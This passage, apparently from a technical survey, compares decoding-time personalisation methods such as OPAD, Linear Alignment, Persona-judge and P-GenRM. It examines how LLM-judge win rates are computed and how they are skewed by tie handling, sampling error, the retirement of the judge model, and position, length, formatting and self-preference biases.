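If these quantities are log-probabilities, this is OPAD's one-step rule with α equal to 1/β. Zhu and colleagues write the formula with ordinary probabilities, which weakens its effect in the example. At α = 0.5, "moonlit" gets 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.425, and "bright" stays ahead. As printed, the two methods differ only in whether they subtract probabilities or log-probabilities and in how strongly they weight the difference.

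Linear Alignment derives a similar rule differently. Gao and colleagues treat the value of an output to the user as an unknown function of the model's raw scores for each token, and approximate this function by a straight line near the original scores. Under this approximation, the best point within a limited distance lies in the direction in which the value rises fastest. That direction is also unknown, so they substitute the change in scores that the principle causes, scale it to a length of one, and add a chosen multiple of it to the original scores. Because of the scaling, the total adjustment is equally large at every token, even where the principle hardly matters, whereas OPAD's adjustment shrinks when the two runs agree. Zhu and colleagues object that a straight-line approximation is reliable only for small changes, and that a principle such as the poet's causes large ones.

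All three methods use the effect of a prompt as a stand-in for a preference, so if the model misinterprets the principle, the error carries over into their results. The evidence is mixed on whether they will remain useful as models improve. Zhu and colleagues found that OPAD's advantage over plain prompting shrank as Vicuna grew from 7 to 33 billion parameters, because larger models already follow instructions better. Gao and colleagues report that Linear Alignment helped larger models more, though these tests used general rather than personal principles.

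### Newer methods

Other methods also intervene while the model is writing, but use a different signal to guide it. *PAD* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) steers the output with a personalised reward model. *Persona-judge* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has one language model check its own words instead of using a reward model. The method is for a user with two preferences. The model drafts a few tokens with one preference in its prompt, then calculates how likely each token is with the other preference there instead. It keeps a token that is at least as likely under the second prompt as under the first. Otherwise, it keeps the token with a probability equal to its likelihood under the second prompt divided by its likelihood under the first, and replaces it if it is rejected. The prompts then swap roles for the next few tokens.

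The acceptance rule comes from speculative decoding, which speeds up a large model by letting a small one write drafts. Speculative decoding is useful because the drafts don't change the probabilities of the final text, but here that property is a problem because it cancels the effect of the drafting prompt. Suppose the drafting prompt gives "moonlit" a probability of 0.30, the checking prompt gives it 0.05, and "bright" is the only alternative. The model drafts "moonlit" 30% of the time and keeps it one time in six, so the word appears 5% of the time, just as it would with the checking prompt alone. The paper proves this for any two distributions.

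The preferences combine only because the roles alternate, so that each short stretch of text follows one preference and continues a stretch that followed the other. A simpler version with fixed roles should write just like a model prompted with the checking preference alone. In the paper, that version averaged 0.90 across reward-model scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, compared with 0.93 for the alternating version and 0.87 for the unmodified model. About half of the improvement therefore seems achievable with a prompt alone.

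*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model that writes out its reasoning and starts from the user's past choices instead of a given principle. The model reads some of those choices and the current question, describes what the user probably wants in this situation, turns the description into weighted criteria, and scores each candidate answer against them. The criteria can therefore change with the situation.

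The training has three stages. The model first imitates evaluations written by o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that could see both the user's choices and any stated preferences. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model sees only a limited history and earns reward for ranking the user's chosen answer first and for producing criteria that cover the preferences it wasn't shown. The last stage adds cases in which the rejected answer is increasingly hard to tell from the chosen one.

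The tests use choices that people made in their own conversations with chatbots, taken from two collections, Chatbot Arena and PRISM. An 8-billion-parameter version of P-GenRM picked the answer the user had chosen 73% of the time on Chatbot Arena and 65% on PRISM, where guessing would give 50%. An ordinary reward model of the same size, trained on everyone's choices together, reached 67% and 63%. Knowledge of the individual thus improved accuracy on both collections.

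Averaging several evaluations raised the results to 76% and 68%. The best mixture combined 16 evaluations based on the user's own history with eight based on the histories of similar users. The eight evaluations based on similar users gave only 67% and 58% on their own, so on PRISM they predicted the user's choices worse than the ordinary reward model did.

P-GenRM only scores answers, so a developer still needs a model to write them. Zhang, Lin and colleagues used its scores to train an answering model with 8 billion parameters, which outperformed models with around 70 billion. But even with the averaging, P-GenRM ranked the wrong answer first in almost a third of the PRISM cases, and a model trained on such a ranking learns to write the kind of answer the user turned down.

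## How GPT-4 Turbo win rates are computed, and what they reported

Zhu and colleagues evaluated OPAD mainly by having GPT-4 Turbo compare its answers with those of other methods. For each dataset and base model, they:

1. drew 400 prompts at random;
2. generated one answer to each prompt with OPAD and another with a rival method, both from the same base model (Vicuna-7B or Mistral-7B);
3. put the prompt, the two answers and the role or principle into a fixed judging prompt;
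4. had GPT-4 Turbo reply with A, B or C, where C means a tie;
5. reported the percentages of the 400 comparisons that OPAD won and lost.

No users take part at any stage, and GPT-4 Turbo's judgment of a role is used in place of the judgments of everyone who might choose it. The 400 comparisons on the DSP data cover only four roles, and the 400 on the Personalized Soups data cover only eight principles. Zhu and colleagues report one average for each set, so a large gain for the poet could hide a small one for the manager. This is plausible because Cheng and colleagues' reward models were worse at recognising the manager's answers than the talk show host's. Testing more prompts would make the averages more precise, but it wouldn't show how OPAD handles principles that weren't tested.

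### The judge's instructions

The judging prompt for the DSP roles gives the role's short name but omits the instructions about manner that the answering model received, so GPT-4 Turbo had to infer how, for example, a corporate manager talks. The only criterion is how well the answer fits the role, so an answer that is wrong or doesn't address the question can win by sounding more like the role. With the prompt for the Personalized Soups principles, GPT-4 Turbo is also asked to judge whether the response "addresses the request well", but the prompt doesn't specify how to weigh this against style.

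Both prompts tell the judge to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names. The length rule is hard to reconcile with two of the eight principles, "concise and to the point" and "very informative, without missing any background information". For example, it is hard to judge which of two answers is more concise without considering their length. GPT-4 Turbo may have followed the principle instead of the rule, or declared more ties on these items, but the published averages don't show which.

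The instructions also conflict about when the judge should decide. They tell it to begin by comparing the responses, but also to make the verdict the first word of its output. GPT-4 Turbo writes its tokens in order, so the explanation comes too late to influence the verdict. Asking for the explanation first would have let the judge work through the comparison before choosing.

Zhu and colleagues don't say whether they swapped the order of the answers or, if they didn't, in which position OPAD's answer appeared. The only safeguard they describe against position bias is telling the judge to ignore order. They also call the judge "GPT4-Turbo" without naming a snapshot (a fixed version of a model). OpenAI lists three for GPT-4 Turbo: two previews, labelled 1106 and 0125, and a version dated 9 April 2024.

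### OPAD's results on roles and principles

The table shows the percentage of comparisons that OPAD won, followed by the percentage it lost, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo. The rest are ties.

| Rival method | DSP, Vicuna | DSP, Mistral | Personalized Soups, Vicuna | Personalized Soups, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No principle | 68.5 / 9.8 | 59.0 / 17.3 | 47.3 / 21.8 | 43.3 / 25.3 |
| Five example answers | 63.8 / 18.3 | 51.5 / 24.5 | 46.0 / 25.5 | 37.5 / 32.0 |
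| Principle in the prompt | 55.5 / 7.3 | 46.8 / 17.3 | 39.3 / 20.8 | 34.3 / 23.8 |
| Self-contrastive decoding | 38.2 / 30.5 | 38.3 / 33.8 | 33.8 / 34.0 | 52.3 / 23.8 |
| Linear Alignment | 36.3 / 16.3 | 32.0 / 26.5 | 31.8 / 24.5 | 37.5 / 32.0 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that OPAD "substantially outperforms all the baselines". It has more wins than losses in 19 of the 20 comparisons. The exception is the comparison against self-contrastive decoding with Vicuna on the Personalized Soups principles, where the percentages correspond to 135 wins and 136 losses.

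The row comparing OPAD with a model that simply had the principle in its prompt is the most informative about OPAD itself. OPAD's lead in that row ranges from about 10 to 48 points. On the Personalized Soups principles, ties were more common than OPAD wins with both base models, making up 40% and 42% of comparisons.

With Mistral on the Personalized Soups principles, two different methods, five example answers and Linear Alignment, have identical percentages of wins, losses and ties. This could be chance, but a copying error seems more likely, in which case at least one of the two results is wrong.

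The personalised tests also compare OPAD with fewer methods than the paper's tests of general helpfulness and harmlessness do. The general tests included best-of-16 sampling, which generates 16 answers and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. With Vicuna, OPAD won 25.3% of comparisons against best-of-16 sampling and lost 36.3%. Against a model trained by reinforcement learning, it won 35.8% and lost 42.3%. The personalised tests include neither method, so they don't show how OPAD compares with them on personalised preferences. Best-of-16 sampling needs a reward model that can recognise the preference, but Cheng and colleagues had already trained one for each DSP domain, so the comparison looks feasible. OPAD does have the advantage of needing no reward model.

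### How the treatment of ties changes the win rate

With Vicuna on the DSP roles, OPAD had 222 wins, 149 ties and 29 losses against putting the principle in the prompt. Its win rate is 55.5% if ties are included in the total but not counted as wins, 74% if each tie counts as half a win, and 88% if ties are excluded. All three figures are correct, but each could give a reader a very different impression of the method.

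The choice can also change which rival looks weakest. These are OPAD's win rates against three of them, again with Vicuna on the DSP roles:

| Rival method | Ties as nothing | Ties as half a win | Ties left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No principle | 68.5% | 79.4% | 87.5% |
| Five example answers | 63.8% | 72.8% | 77.7% |
| Principle in the prompt | 55.5% | 74.1% | 88.4% |

Putting the principle in the prompt often tied with OPAD but rarely beat it, so its rank among the three rivals depends on how ties are counted. It appears to be the strongest if ties stay in the total but don't count as wins for OPAD, and the weakest if ties are left out.

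The way ties are counted also affects which setting looks better. Zhu and colleagues also tested OPAD at β = 1, which steers more strongly than the β = 2 they used for personal principles. Wins rose slightly, from 55.5% to 57.0%, but losses rose from 7.3% to 18.8%. β = 1 is therefore slightly better by wins alone, but worse if a tie counts as half a win (69% against 74%). The extra losses matter to users because those answers were less like the requested role than the ones from plain prompting, and a win percentage alone leaves them out. Reporting both wins and losses, as Zhu and colleagues do, lets readers apply any of the three rules.

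### Sampling error

A different draw of 400 prompts would have given somewhat different percentages. To estimate how different, score each comparison +1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. If w is the share of wins and l the share of losses, the average score is w − l, which is OPAD's lead. The average of the squared scores is w + l, because wins and losses both square to 1. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average, so over n prompts

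standard error of the lead = √[ (w + l − (w − l)²) / n ]

In one test on the DSP roles with Vicuna-33B, a larger model, OPAD won 25.3% of comparisons against Linear Alignment and lost 21.8%. This 3.5-point lead has a standard error of √[(0.47 − 0.001)/400], or 3.4 points, which gives a 95% interval from roughly −3 to +10 points. The result is therefore consistent with a modest advantage for OPAD, no difference, or a small advantage for Linear Alignment. Showing that a 3.5-point lead is above zero would take about 1,500 prompts.

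The same calculation puts the whole interval for OPAD's lead above zero in 13 of the 20 personalised comparisons judged by GPT-4 Turbo. Eleven of these are against the simple baselines (no principle, five examples, and the principle in the prompt). The other two are among the eight comparisons with self-contrastive decoding and Linear Alignment, the two methods most like OPAD.

Pooling the results across datasets and base models strengthens the case for OPAD. Across all four combinations, it won 34% of comparisons with Linear Alignment and lost 25%, a gap too large to be explained by the choice of prompts. Against self-contrastive decoding it won 41% and lost 31%, but most of that lead comes from Mistral on the Personalized Soups principles. Without that result the figures are 37% and 33%, and the interval for the difference includes zero. There is good evidence that OPAD improves on a plain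 prompt, at least as judged by GPT-4 Turbo, but only weak evidence that its particular formula beats the older one.

These intervals only account for random variation in the choice of prompts. They would be just as narrow if GPT-4 Turbo consistently favoured one method's style or the response in one position.

### Changing the judge

Some of the OPAD paper's win rates come from Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, which Zhu and colleagues used instead of GPT-4 Turbo to save money. It judged their tests on models of different sizes and on Meta's smaller Llama models. These tests include the Vicuna-33B example and the ones showing that OPAD's advantage over plain prompting shrinks as Vicuna gets larger. They justify the substitution on the grounds that Llama-3-70B's agreement with people is high, only slightly below GPT-4 Turbo's. That figure comes from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instruction-following,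 so it doesn't show that the two models agree in tests involving poets and managers.

Both judges assessed OPAD with Vicuna-7B, so their results can be compared directly. The table shows OPAD's lead, in points, on the DSP roles and on HH-RLHF, a dataset about general helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Rival method | HH-RLHF, GPT-4 Turbo | HH-RLHF, Llama-3-70B | DSP, GPT-4 Turbo | DSP, Llama-3-70B |
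|---|---|---|---|---|
| No principle | 12.2 | 27.5 | 58.7 | 67.8 |
| Five example answers | 7.5 | 29.3 | 45.5 | 65.5 |
| Principle in the prompt | 12.3 | 16.0 | 48.2 | 48.5 |
| Self-contrastive decoding | 12.8 | 3.5 | 7.7 | 3.9 |
| Linear Alignment | 1.1 | 2.8 | 20.0 | 16.0 |

OPAD came out ahead in all ten cases. On the DSP roles, the two judge models gave it almost the same lead over putting the principle in the prompt, but the size of its other leads varied a good deal between judges. On HH-RLHF, OPAD beat the model without a principle by 41.5% to 29.3% with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, and by 51.3% to 23.8% with Llama-3-70B, a lead more than twice as large.

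The paper doesn't state whether the two judges saw the same 400 prompts. If each had its own random draw, some of the difference between the two leads would be luck, but probably not all of it, since the difference is about 15 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 27.

The order of the competing methods also changes with the judge. Under GPT-4 Turbo, OPAD's largest lead on HH-RLHF is over self-contrastive decoding, and it is statistically clear. Under Llama-3-70B, that lead is among the smallest, and its interval includes zero. Whether OPAD appears to improve on the older method for general helpfulness therefore depends on which model is the judge.

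For HH-RLHF, the principle given to OPAD closely resembles the judge's marking criteria. Both include avoiding inaccuracies, keeping to the topic and adding background information. The model without a principle was not given these criteria, which partly explains its losses to OPAD.

### The aggregated win rate in Personalized Soups

Each simulated user in Jang and colleagues' study holds three preferences. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers on one preference at a time, so the researchers needed a way to combine three verdicts into one. They first gave GPT-4 three example comparisons: a tie because neither answer showed the preference, a clear win, and a narrow win between two good answers.

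For each prompt and user, the calculation adds up the three verdicts, with +1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. A positive total makes the whole comparison a win, a negative total makes it a loss, and zero makes it a tie. The final figure leaves out the ties:

aggregated win rate = wins / (wins + losses)

Suppose that a user wants simple, complete and friendly answers, and that the judge compares method X with method Y on three prompts:

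| Prompt | Simple | Complete | Friendly | Total | Result for X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +3 | win |
| 2 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | loss |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | loss |

X won four of the nine separate verdicts and lost three, but its aggregated win rate is one in three, or 33%. Winning on all three preferences counts the same as leading by one point. The rule also treats the three preferences as equally important, so an answer that is simple, complete and rude counts as a win for a user who may care mostly about friendliness.

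Jang and colleagues applied this to 50 prompts and eight users, which gives 400 comparisons for each pair of methods. Between their two best methods, Personalized Soups had 174 wins, Prompted-MORL had 154, and 72 comparisons were ties. The aggregated win rate of Personalized Soups is therefore 174/328, or 53%. Treating the comparisons as independent gives a 95% interval of about 48% to 58%, which includes an even contest. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the same 50 prompts recur for every user, and a question that one method handles badly can cost it up to eight comparisons. (When crowdworkers judged the same two methods, Prompted-MORL came out ahead.)

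Results varied more between users than the average suggests. For the user who wants simple, concise and friendly answers, Prompted-MORL won 25 comparisons to 19. For the one who wants expert, concise and unfriendly answers, Personalized Soups won 25 to 10. These results don't show that each method suits a different kind of user, because with eight users and 50 prompts each, chance alone would produce at least one split as uneven as 25 to 10 roughly one time in seven.

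The average also depends on which users the experimenters simulate. After Jang and colleagues added the sassy and sarcastic styles, the win rate of Personalized Soups over Prompted-MORL rose from 53% to 59%. Some of that change may have come from retraining Prompted-MORL on the new combinations.

Jang and colleagues also used the 50 evaluation prompts to choose among saved versions of each trained policy, keeping the one with the highest average reward on those prompts. This gives the trained methods a small advantage over plain prompting, which had no versions to choose from. Using a separate set of prompts to choose the version would have removed this advantage.

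The two papers' headline win rates can't be compared directly because they treat ties differently. OPAD reports 55.5% against a baseline with the principle in the prompt, and Personalized Soups reports 55.0% against its own version of that baseline. Personalized Soups leaves out ties, and doing the same for OPAD raises its figure to 88%. This doesn't show that OPAD is the better method, because OPAD had to satisfy one preference at a time while Personalized Soups had to satisfy three, and the two papers used different base models, prompts and judges.

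### A win rate from 2026

A more recent paper reports personalised win rates without giving the judge a personal standard. Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, train a model to serve users with conflicting preferences while keeping each user's data on that user's device. They simulate the conflict with HH-RLHF by giving half of the users only comparisons about helpfulness and the other half only comparisons about harmlessness. The system infers each user's type from their data.

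With ten users and Gemma-2B, a small Google model, the method had a win rate of 73.2% for helpfulness and 96.3% for harmlessness against the same model without the training. A competing method that trains a single model for all users reached 52.3% and 83.1%.

The paper gives only one judging prompt for these win rates, which tells the judge to "pick the response that is more helpful and harmless". It doesn't mention a user or which of the two qualities they prefer. Koo and colleagues may have obtained separate figures by running the same prompt on questions from each half of the dataset, though they don't explain this. If so, the user's preference affected which questions the judge saw but not the standard it applied. A user who puts helpfulness first might want a frank answer that a judge looking for both qualities would mark down. Koo and colleagues also used the same prompt, word for word,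 to train their reward model, so the system was trained on the same question the judge was given.

Other parts of the set-up make the numbers harder to interpret:

- The judge must choose A or B, with no option to call a tie. Two equally good answers still produce a win for one side.
- The trained model's answer is always Response A, so any preference for the first or second position affects every comparison in the same direction. Since all the methods have the same place against the same opponent, this should distort their ranking less than the win rates themselves.
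- Each evaluation uses at most 30 prompts. A win rate of 73% from 30 independent verdicts has a 95% interval of about 57% to 89%.
- The main text names GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, as the judge. The appendix gives the cheaper GPT-4o mini as the default.

Koo and colleagues report the helpfulness result as 73.21 ± 1.15 without defining the second number. If 1.15 is a standard error that accounts for the choice of prompts, it would require about 1,500 independent verdicts, 50 times the stated maximum for one evaluation. It may instead be the variation between training runs evaluated on the same few prompts, which is useful to know but is weak evidence of how the model would do on other questions.

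Their method leads in every condition they tested, with two base models and 10, 50 or 100 users, and this consistency is harder to dismiss than a single result from 30 prompts. It supports the claim that the trained models write answers that a general judge picks more often. Testing whether each user got the kind of answer they preferred would require a judging prompt that names the preference.

### GPT-4 Turbo's retirement

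OpenAI shut down both preview snapshots of GPT-4 Turbo on 26 March 2026 and scheduled the April 2024 snapshot for shutdown on 23 October 2026, though its schedule lists the older preview under both dates. By November, after the second date had passed, OpenAI no longer listed GPT-4 Turbo among its upcoming shutdowns. The March and October dates also apply to the 2023 snapshots of the original GPT-4, which Jang and colleagues used as their judge.

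Another laboratory can still generate the answers for the OPAD experiment again. Vicuna and Mistral are available to download, Zhu and colleagues published their code, and greedy decoding should produce nearly the same answers each time. Repeating the judging is harder. OpenAI may provide some developers with dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown, but nobody else can have GPT-4 Turbo judge the answers again. If the original verdicts still exist, a reader could recount the wins and ties, but couldn't find out what GPT-4 Turbo would have chosen with the answers in the opposite order.

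The missing snapshot name was already a problem before the shutdown. Anyone who repeated the test in 2025 and got a different result couldn't have known whether the cause was a different snapshot, a different order of answers or a mistake.

Experimenters can switch to a newer judge, and OpenAI recommended GPT-5.6 Sol as the substitute for GPT-4 Turbo. It advises customers to run representative requests through the old and new models before switching. For a judge, that would mean giving both models the same pairs of answers and counting how often their verdicts differ. Now that GPT-4 Turbo is no longer running, experimenters who haven't made this comparison can do so only if they kept its verdicts.

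Researchers can still use a newer judge to test whether OPAD beats plain prompting, which for most purposes matters more than whether GPT-4 Turbo returned 222 wins. But the newer judge's figures can't be compared directly with the published ones. Replacing GPT-4 Turbo with Llama-3-70B changed one of OPAD's leads from 12 points to 27, and a newer model could change it by as much in either direction. To compare a new method with OPAD, researchers have to generate OPAD's answers again and have the same judge compare them with the new method's.

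The results from Llama-3-70B are easier to repeat, because anyone with suitable hardware can download the model and keep it indefinitely. Zhu and colleagues chose it because it was cheaper, and the win rates it produced are now the ones in their paper that others can check. Others may have only until 14 January 2027 to repeat Koo and colleagues' results, because OpenAI plans to shut down both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini that day.

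## Experiments on the judge's biases

Judges respond to features of an answer that no principle mentions, so a win rate can change for reasons unrelated to the user. Researchers look for these features by changing one thing about a pair of answers, such as their order or length, and checking whether the verdict changes. Few of these experiments used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, and in most the judge was asked about general quality instead of one person's preferences, so they are indirect evidence about personalised win rates.

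### Position

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known test of position bias in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They had GPT-3.5 answer each of 80 questions twice to produce pairs of very similar answers, then asked three models to compare each pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times on 65% of the pairs. It favoured whichever came first on 30% and whichever came second on 5%. Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, favoured whichever came first on 75%. GPT-4's explanations did not reveal this bias. When it compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan, it described whichever came first as more detailed.

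The judging prompt in this test told the models to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names. GPT-4 was still inconsistent on 35% of the pairs, so telling a judge to ignore order is a poor substitute for showing it both orders. Zhu and colleagues later gave GPT-4 Turbo the same three instructions in their tests of OPAD.

Suppose two methods are equally good, ties aren't allowed, and the judge picks the first answer 60% of the time. If one method, X, always comes first, its win rate is 60%. If the judge compares every pair in both orders, X wins 60% of the comparisons when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, which averages to 50%. Assigning the order at random gives the same result on average with half as many comparisons.

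Swapping the order of the responses removes the advantage of coming first, but it doesn't show which response is better when the judge chooses by position. Suppose X is better on 70% of prompts, and the judge chooses by position on half of the pairs and correctly on the other half. X's win rate is then 85% if it always comes first and 60% with swapping, instead of the correct 70%. Zheng and colleagues count a pair as a tie if the verdict changes with the order. Under that rule, X has 35% wins, 15% losses and 50% ties, which gives it a lead of 20 points instead of 40.

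Zhu and colleagues don't report whether they swapped the order of the answers. If a judge as inconsistent as GPT-4 compared two equally good methods in a fixed order, the first method would lead by about 25 points (30% minus 5%). Eleven of OPAD's 19 leads on roles and principles under GPT-4 Turbo are smaller than that. The 25-point estimate is close to a worst case, because a poetic answer and a plain one are much easier to tell apart than two attempts by GPT-3.5, and OPAD's answers may not have come first. Even so, the order of the answers matters more to those 11 results than the choice of 400 prompts.

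Whether newer judges still show position bias depends on the test. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) calls the bias negligible because five judges hardly ever favoured either position when both answers were identical. But a judge can recognise identical answers and declare a tie. Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that their judges always did so, but that the same judges showed position bias when the answers were only similar.

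*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) used ordinary pairs of answers to test 21 judges, including the strongest models of spring 2026. Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost perfectly balanced. GPT-5.4 deviated from an even split by 8 points, more than the much older GPT-4o (4.5 points), and the small model Qwen 3 8B deviated by 19 points. Repeating the same comparison wouldn't have exposed the problem, because Qwen 3 8B gave very stable verdicts as long as the order stayed the same.

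Some judges are less consistent than chance when the order of the two responses is swapped. Choosing by coin toss would reverse the verdict on half of all pairs. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), the four open models tested reversed their verdicts on 55% of pairs overall, and Gemma 2 did so on 79%.

The direction of the bias also varies. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that the first answer won most of the repeated verdicts on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), the same model chose the same position in both orders on 300 pairs of summaries, and on 273 of them it chose the second. An experimenter therefore can't correct a fixed-order win rate by subtracting a standard amount. The federated-learning study by Koo and colleagues always put the trained model's answer first and may have used GPT-4o mini as the judge, so the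 fixed order could have raised or lowered the 73% win rate.

Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, found one cause of the changing direction of position bias. They placed a news article either before or after two summaries of it. The summary next to the article had the advantage in seven of eight combinations of judge and layout. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the summaries reversed between 24% and 53% of the verdicts.

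They also tested two remedies. One was to allow ties, so that the judge didn't have to guess when it couldn't separate two answers. In six of eight settings, however, this made its overall verdicts differ more often between the two orders. With GPT-5-mini and the article first, outright reversals fell from 27% to 13% of pairs, but on another 26% the judge declared a tie in one order and a winner in the other.

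Allowing ties worked much better when the judge also wrote an analysis of the summaries before comparing them on each criterion. Together, the two changes cut disagreement by 44% to 65%. In the OPAD tests, GPT-4 Turbo could declare ties but had to give its verdict before any explanation.

Consistency came at a price. With both changes, the judges named the same winner in both orders on only 9% to 29% of pairs, and most of the rest were ties. At that rate, 400 prompts would produce between about 36 and 117 clear verdicts. (The summaries were unusually alike, so answers in contrasting styles should produce more.)

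### Length

Zheng and colleagues tested for length bias. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and had GPT-4 insert a reworded copy of the list before the original, which made each answer longer but no more informative. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version in 21 cases, and GPT-4 in two.

GPT-4 Turbo has been tested as a judge on AlpacaEval, a benchmark on which it compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with baseline answers that GPT-4 Turbo also wrote. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 Turbo as the model being tested too, and varied only the instruction about length. Its win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible. Some of that gap may be deserved, since a more detailed answer can contain more useful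 information.

Their remedy is a regression that predicts the judge's verdicts from three terms:

P(model wins) = logistic(model + length + instruction)

The logistic function turns the sum of the model, length and instruction terms into a probability, as the Bradley–Terry model does with a gap in rewards. The model term represents the general difference in quality between the model and the baseline. The length term depends on how much longer one answer is, and the instruction term allows for some questions being harder for the baseline. After fitting the regression, the experimenter sets the length term to zero and recalculates the win rate. If a model's only advantage is a length term of 0.6, its win rate falls from 65% to 50%.

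With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rates in the concise and detailed conditions moved to 41.9% and 51.6%. The ranking of models also came closer to that of Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers, with the rank correlation rising from 0.94 to 0.98. The correction can also be gamed. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except the good ones that were about as long as the baseline's. This raised its score from 3.7% to 25.9%, because the regression attributed the defeats to length. Adding a penalty on large length terms reduced the gamed score to 12.2%.

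Recent measurements of length bias seem to contradict each other. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between verdicts and differences in length for any of their 21 judges. Soumik had judges compare answers with versions about 2.8 times as long that were meant to be no better, and measured bias as the share of verdicts for the longer version minus the share for the shorter one. Llama 3.3 70B favoured the longer version by 44 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 40, while GPT-4o was nearly neutral (−4) and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the shorter version somewhat (−12).

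Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were also among Norman and colleagues' judges, so the difference probably comes from the experimental method. Ordinary answers differ in many ways besides length, and those other differences can hide a bias towards padding. Soumik's test better shows what happens when an alignment method only makes answers longer.

Telling the judge to disregard length has little effect. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, gave this instruction to four open judges comparing answers to scientific questions, and at least 97% of each judge's verdicts stayed the same. Two of them, Gemma and Qwen, strongly preferred longer answers, but the researchers who judged the same answers did not.

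Making the answers equally long before judging is more effective. Zarei and colleagues had models rewrite their summaries until nearly all were within 10% of a target length. The longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons before the rewriting and 57% after it.

Both the regression and the rewriting are a problem when length is part of what the user wants. Dubois and colleagues state that their method assumes one would like to compare the answers as if they had the same length, but a user whose principle is "concise and to the point" would not want this. Suppose that a method answers this user in 80 words where the baseline takes 200, and that the judge picks the shorter answer 80% of the time purely because it is shorter. If the regression attributes all of this to length, the corrected win rate is 50%, and the method appears no better than the baseline although it did exactly what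 the user asked.

A single length correction for the whole Personalized Soups test would have another problem, because shorter answers should tend to win under "concise and to the point" and longer ones under "very informative". One length term fitted to both would average the two effects and describe neither accurately. The correction makes more sense for a principle such as "friendly", which doesn't mention length.

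*From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a verdict can depend on the user. Judges compared GPT-5.1 with the smaller GPT-OSS-20B on the same standard coding problems from the points of view of four described users. GPT-5.1 won 1% of comparisons for the intermediate programmer, 3% for the beginner, 8% for the researcher and 91% for the advanced programmer. Real programmers may not divide so sharply, since the judges had only descriptions of users. Still, correcting for the features behind those verdicts as if they were bias would help some of these users and harm others.

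### Differences in taste between judges

Judges differ in their preferences for formatting as well as length. Soumik also showed five judges the same content as plain prose and with markdown, the code for headings, bold type and bullet points. Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured markdown by 76 points, Claude Sonnet 4 by 68 and Llama 3.3 by 40, but GPT-4o by only 10. Two people who judged 30 of the pairs chose markdown 57% of the time on average. This could matter in a test of personalisation because an answer in the style of a close friend rarely needs headings, and a judge that favours them may penalise the answer for the plain style that suits the user.

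The effect of citations also varied by judge in Hou and colleagues' study. More citations made an answer much less likely to win with Skywork, a model trained specifically as a judge, but had no clear effect with Gemma or Qwen.

These differences affect individual verdicts more than overall rankings. Zarei and colleagues' four judges ranked the summarising models in broadly similar orders, but agreement between the judges, measured by Cohen's κ (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement), ranged only from 0.29 to 0.52. Dubois and colleagues ranked five models with three judges and got the same order each time, but the win rates varied. Mistral Large's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 33% with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, 28% with Claude 3 Opus and 46% with Mistral Large itself.

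Different biases about length or formatting could also explain why OPAD's leads changed when Llama-3-70B replaced GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, though no one seems to have tested this.

### Self-preference

Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own text or text like it, may explain part of the 46% that Mistral Large gave itself. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because Mistral Large also rated every other challenger, including GPT-3.5, higher than the other two judges did. A judge may also choose its own answers because they are better. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, but they had too little data to decide whether this was bias.

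Awuni and colleagues separated bias from quality by comparing how different judges treated the same candidate. Their judges came from four families of open models, and none judged its own answers, only those of a related model. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7% of the available support, while the other three judges gave them 42.1%. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0%, while the others gave them 54.4%. Both judges therefore showed a bias of about 7.6 percentage points, even though the Yi judge's figure was close to an even split. Across the four families, the bias ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points.

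Familiarity may explain much of this family preference. On average, a judge assigned the tokens in its own family's answers about twice the probability it assigned to those in other answers. Accounting for this difference reduced the measured preference by 61%, although this doesn't prove that familiarity was the cause. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style by having ten models judge sets of story constraints chosen from a common list. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had made each selection.

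Many earlier estimates of self-preference were probably too high. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeated four well-known studies and checked how uncertain the judges were in comparisons that didn't include their own answers. On average, this uncertainty accounted for 90% of the self-preference the original methods had measured.

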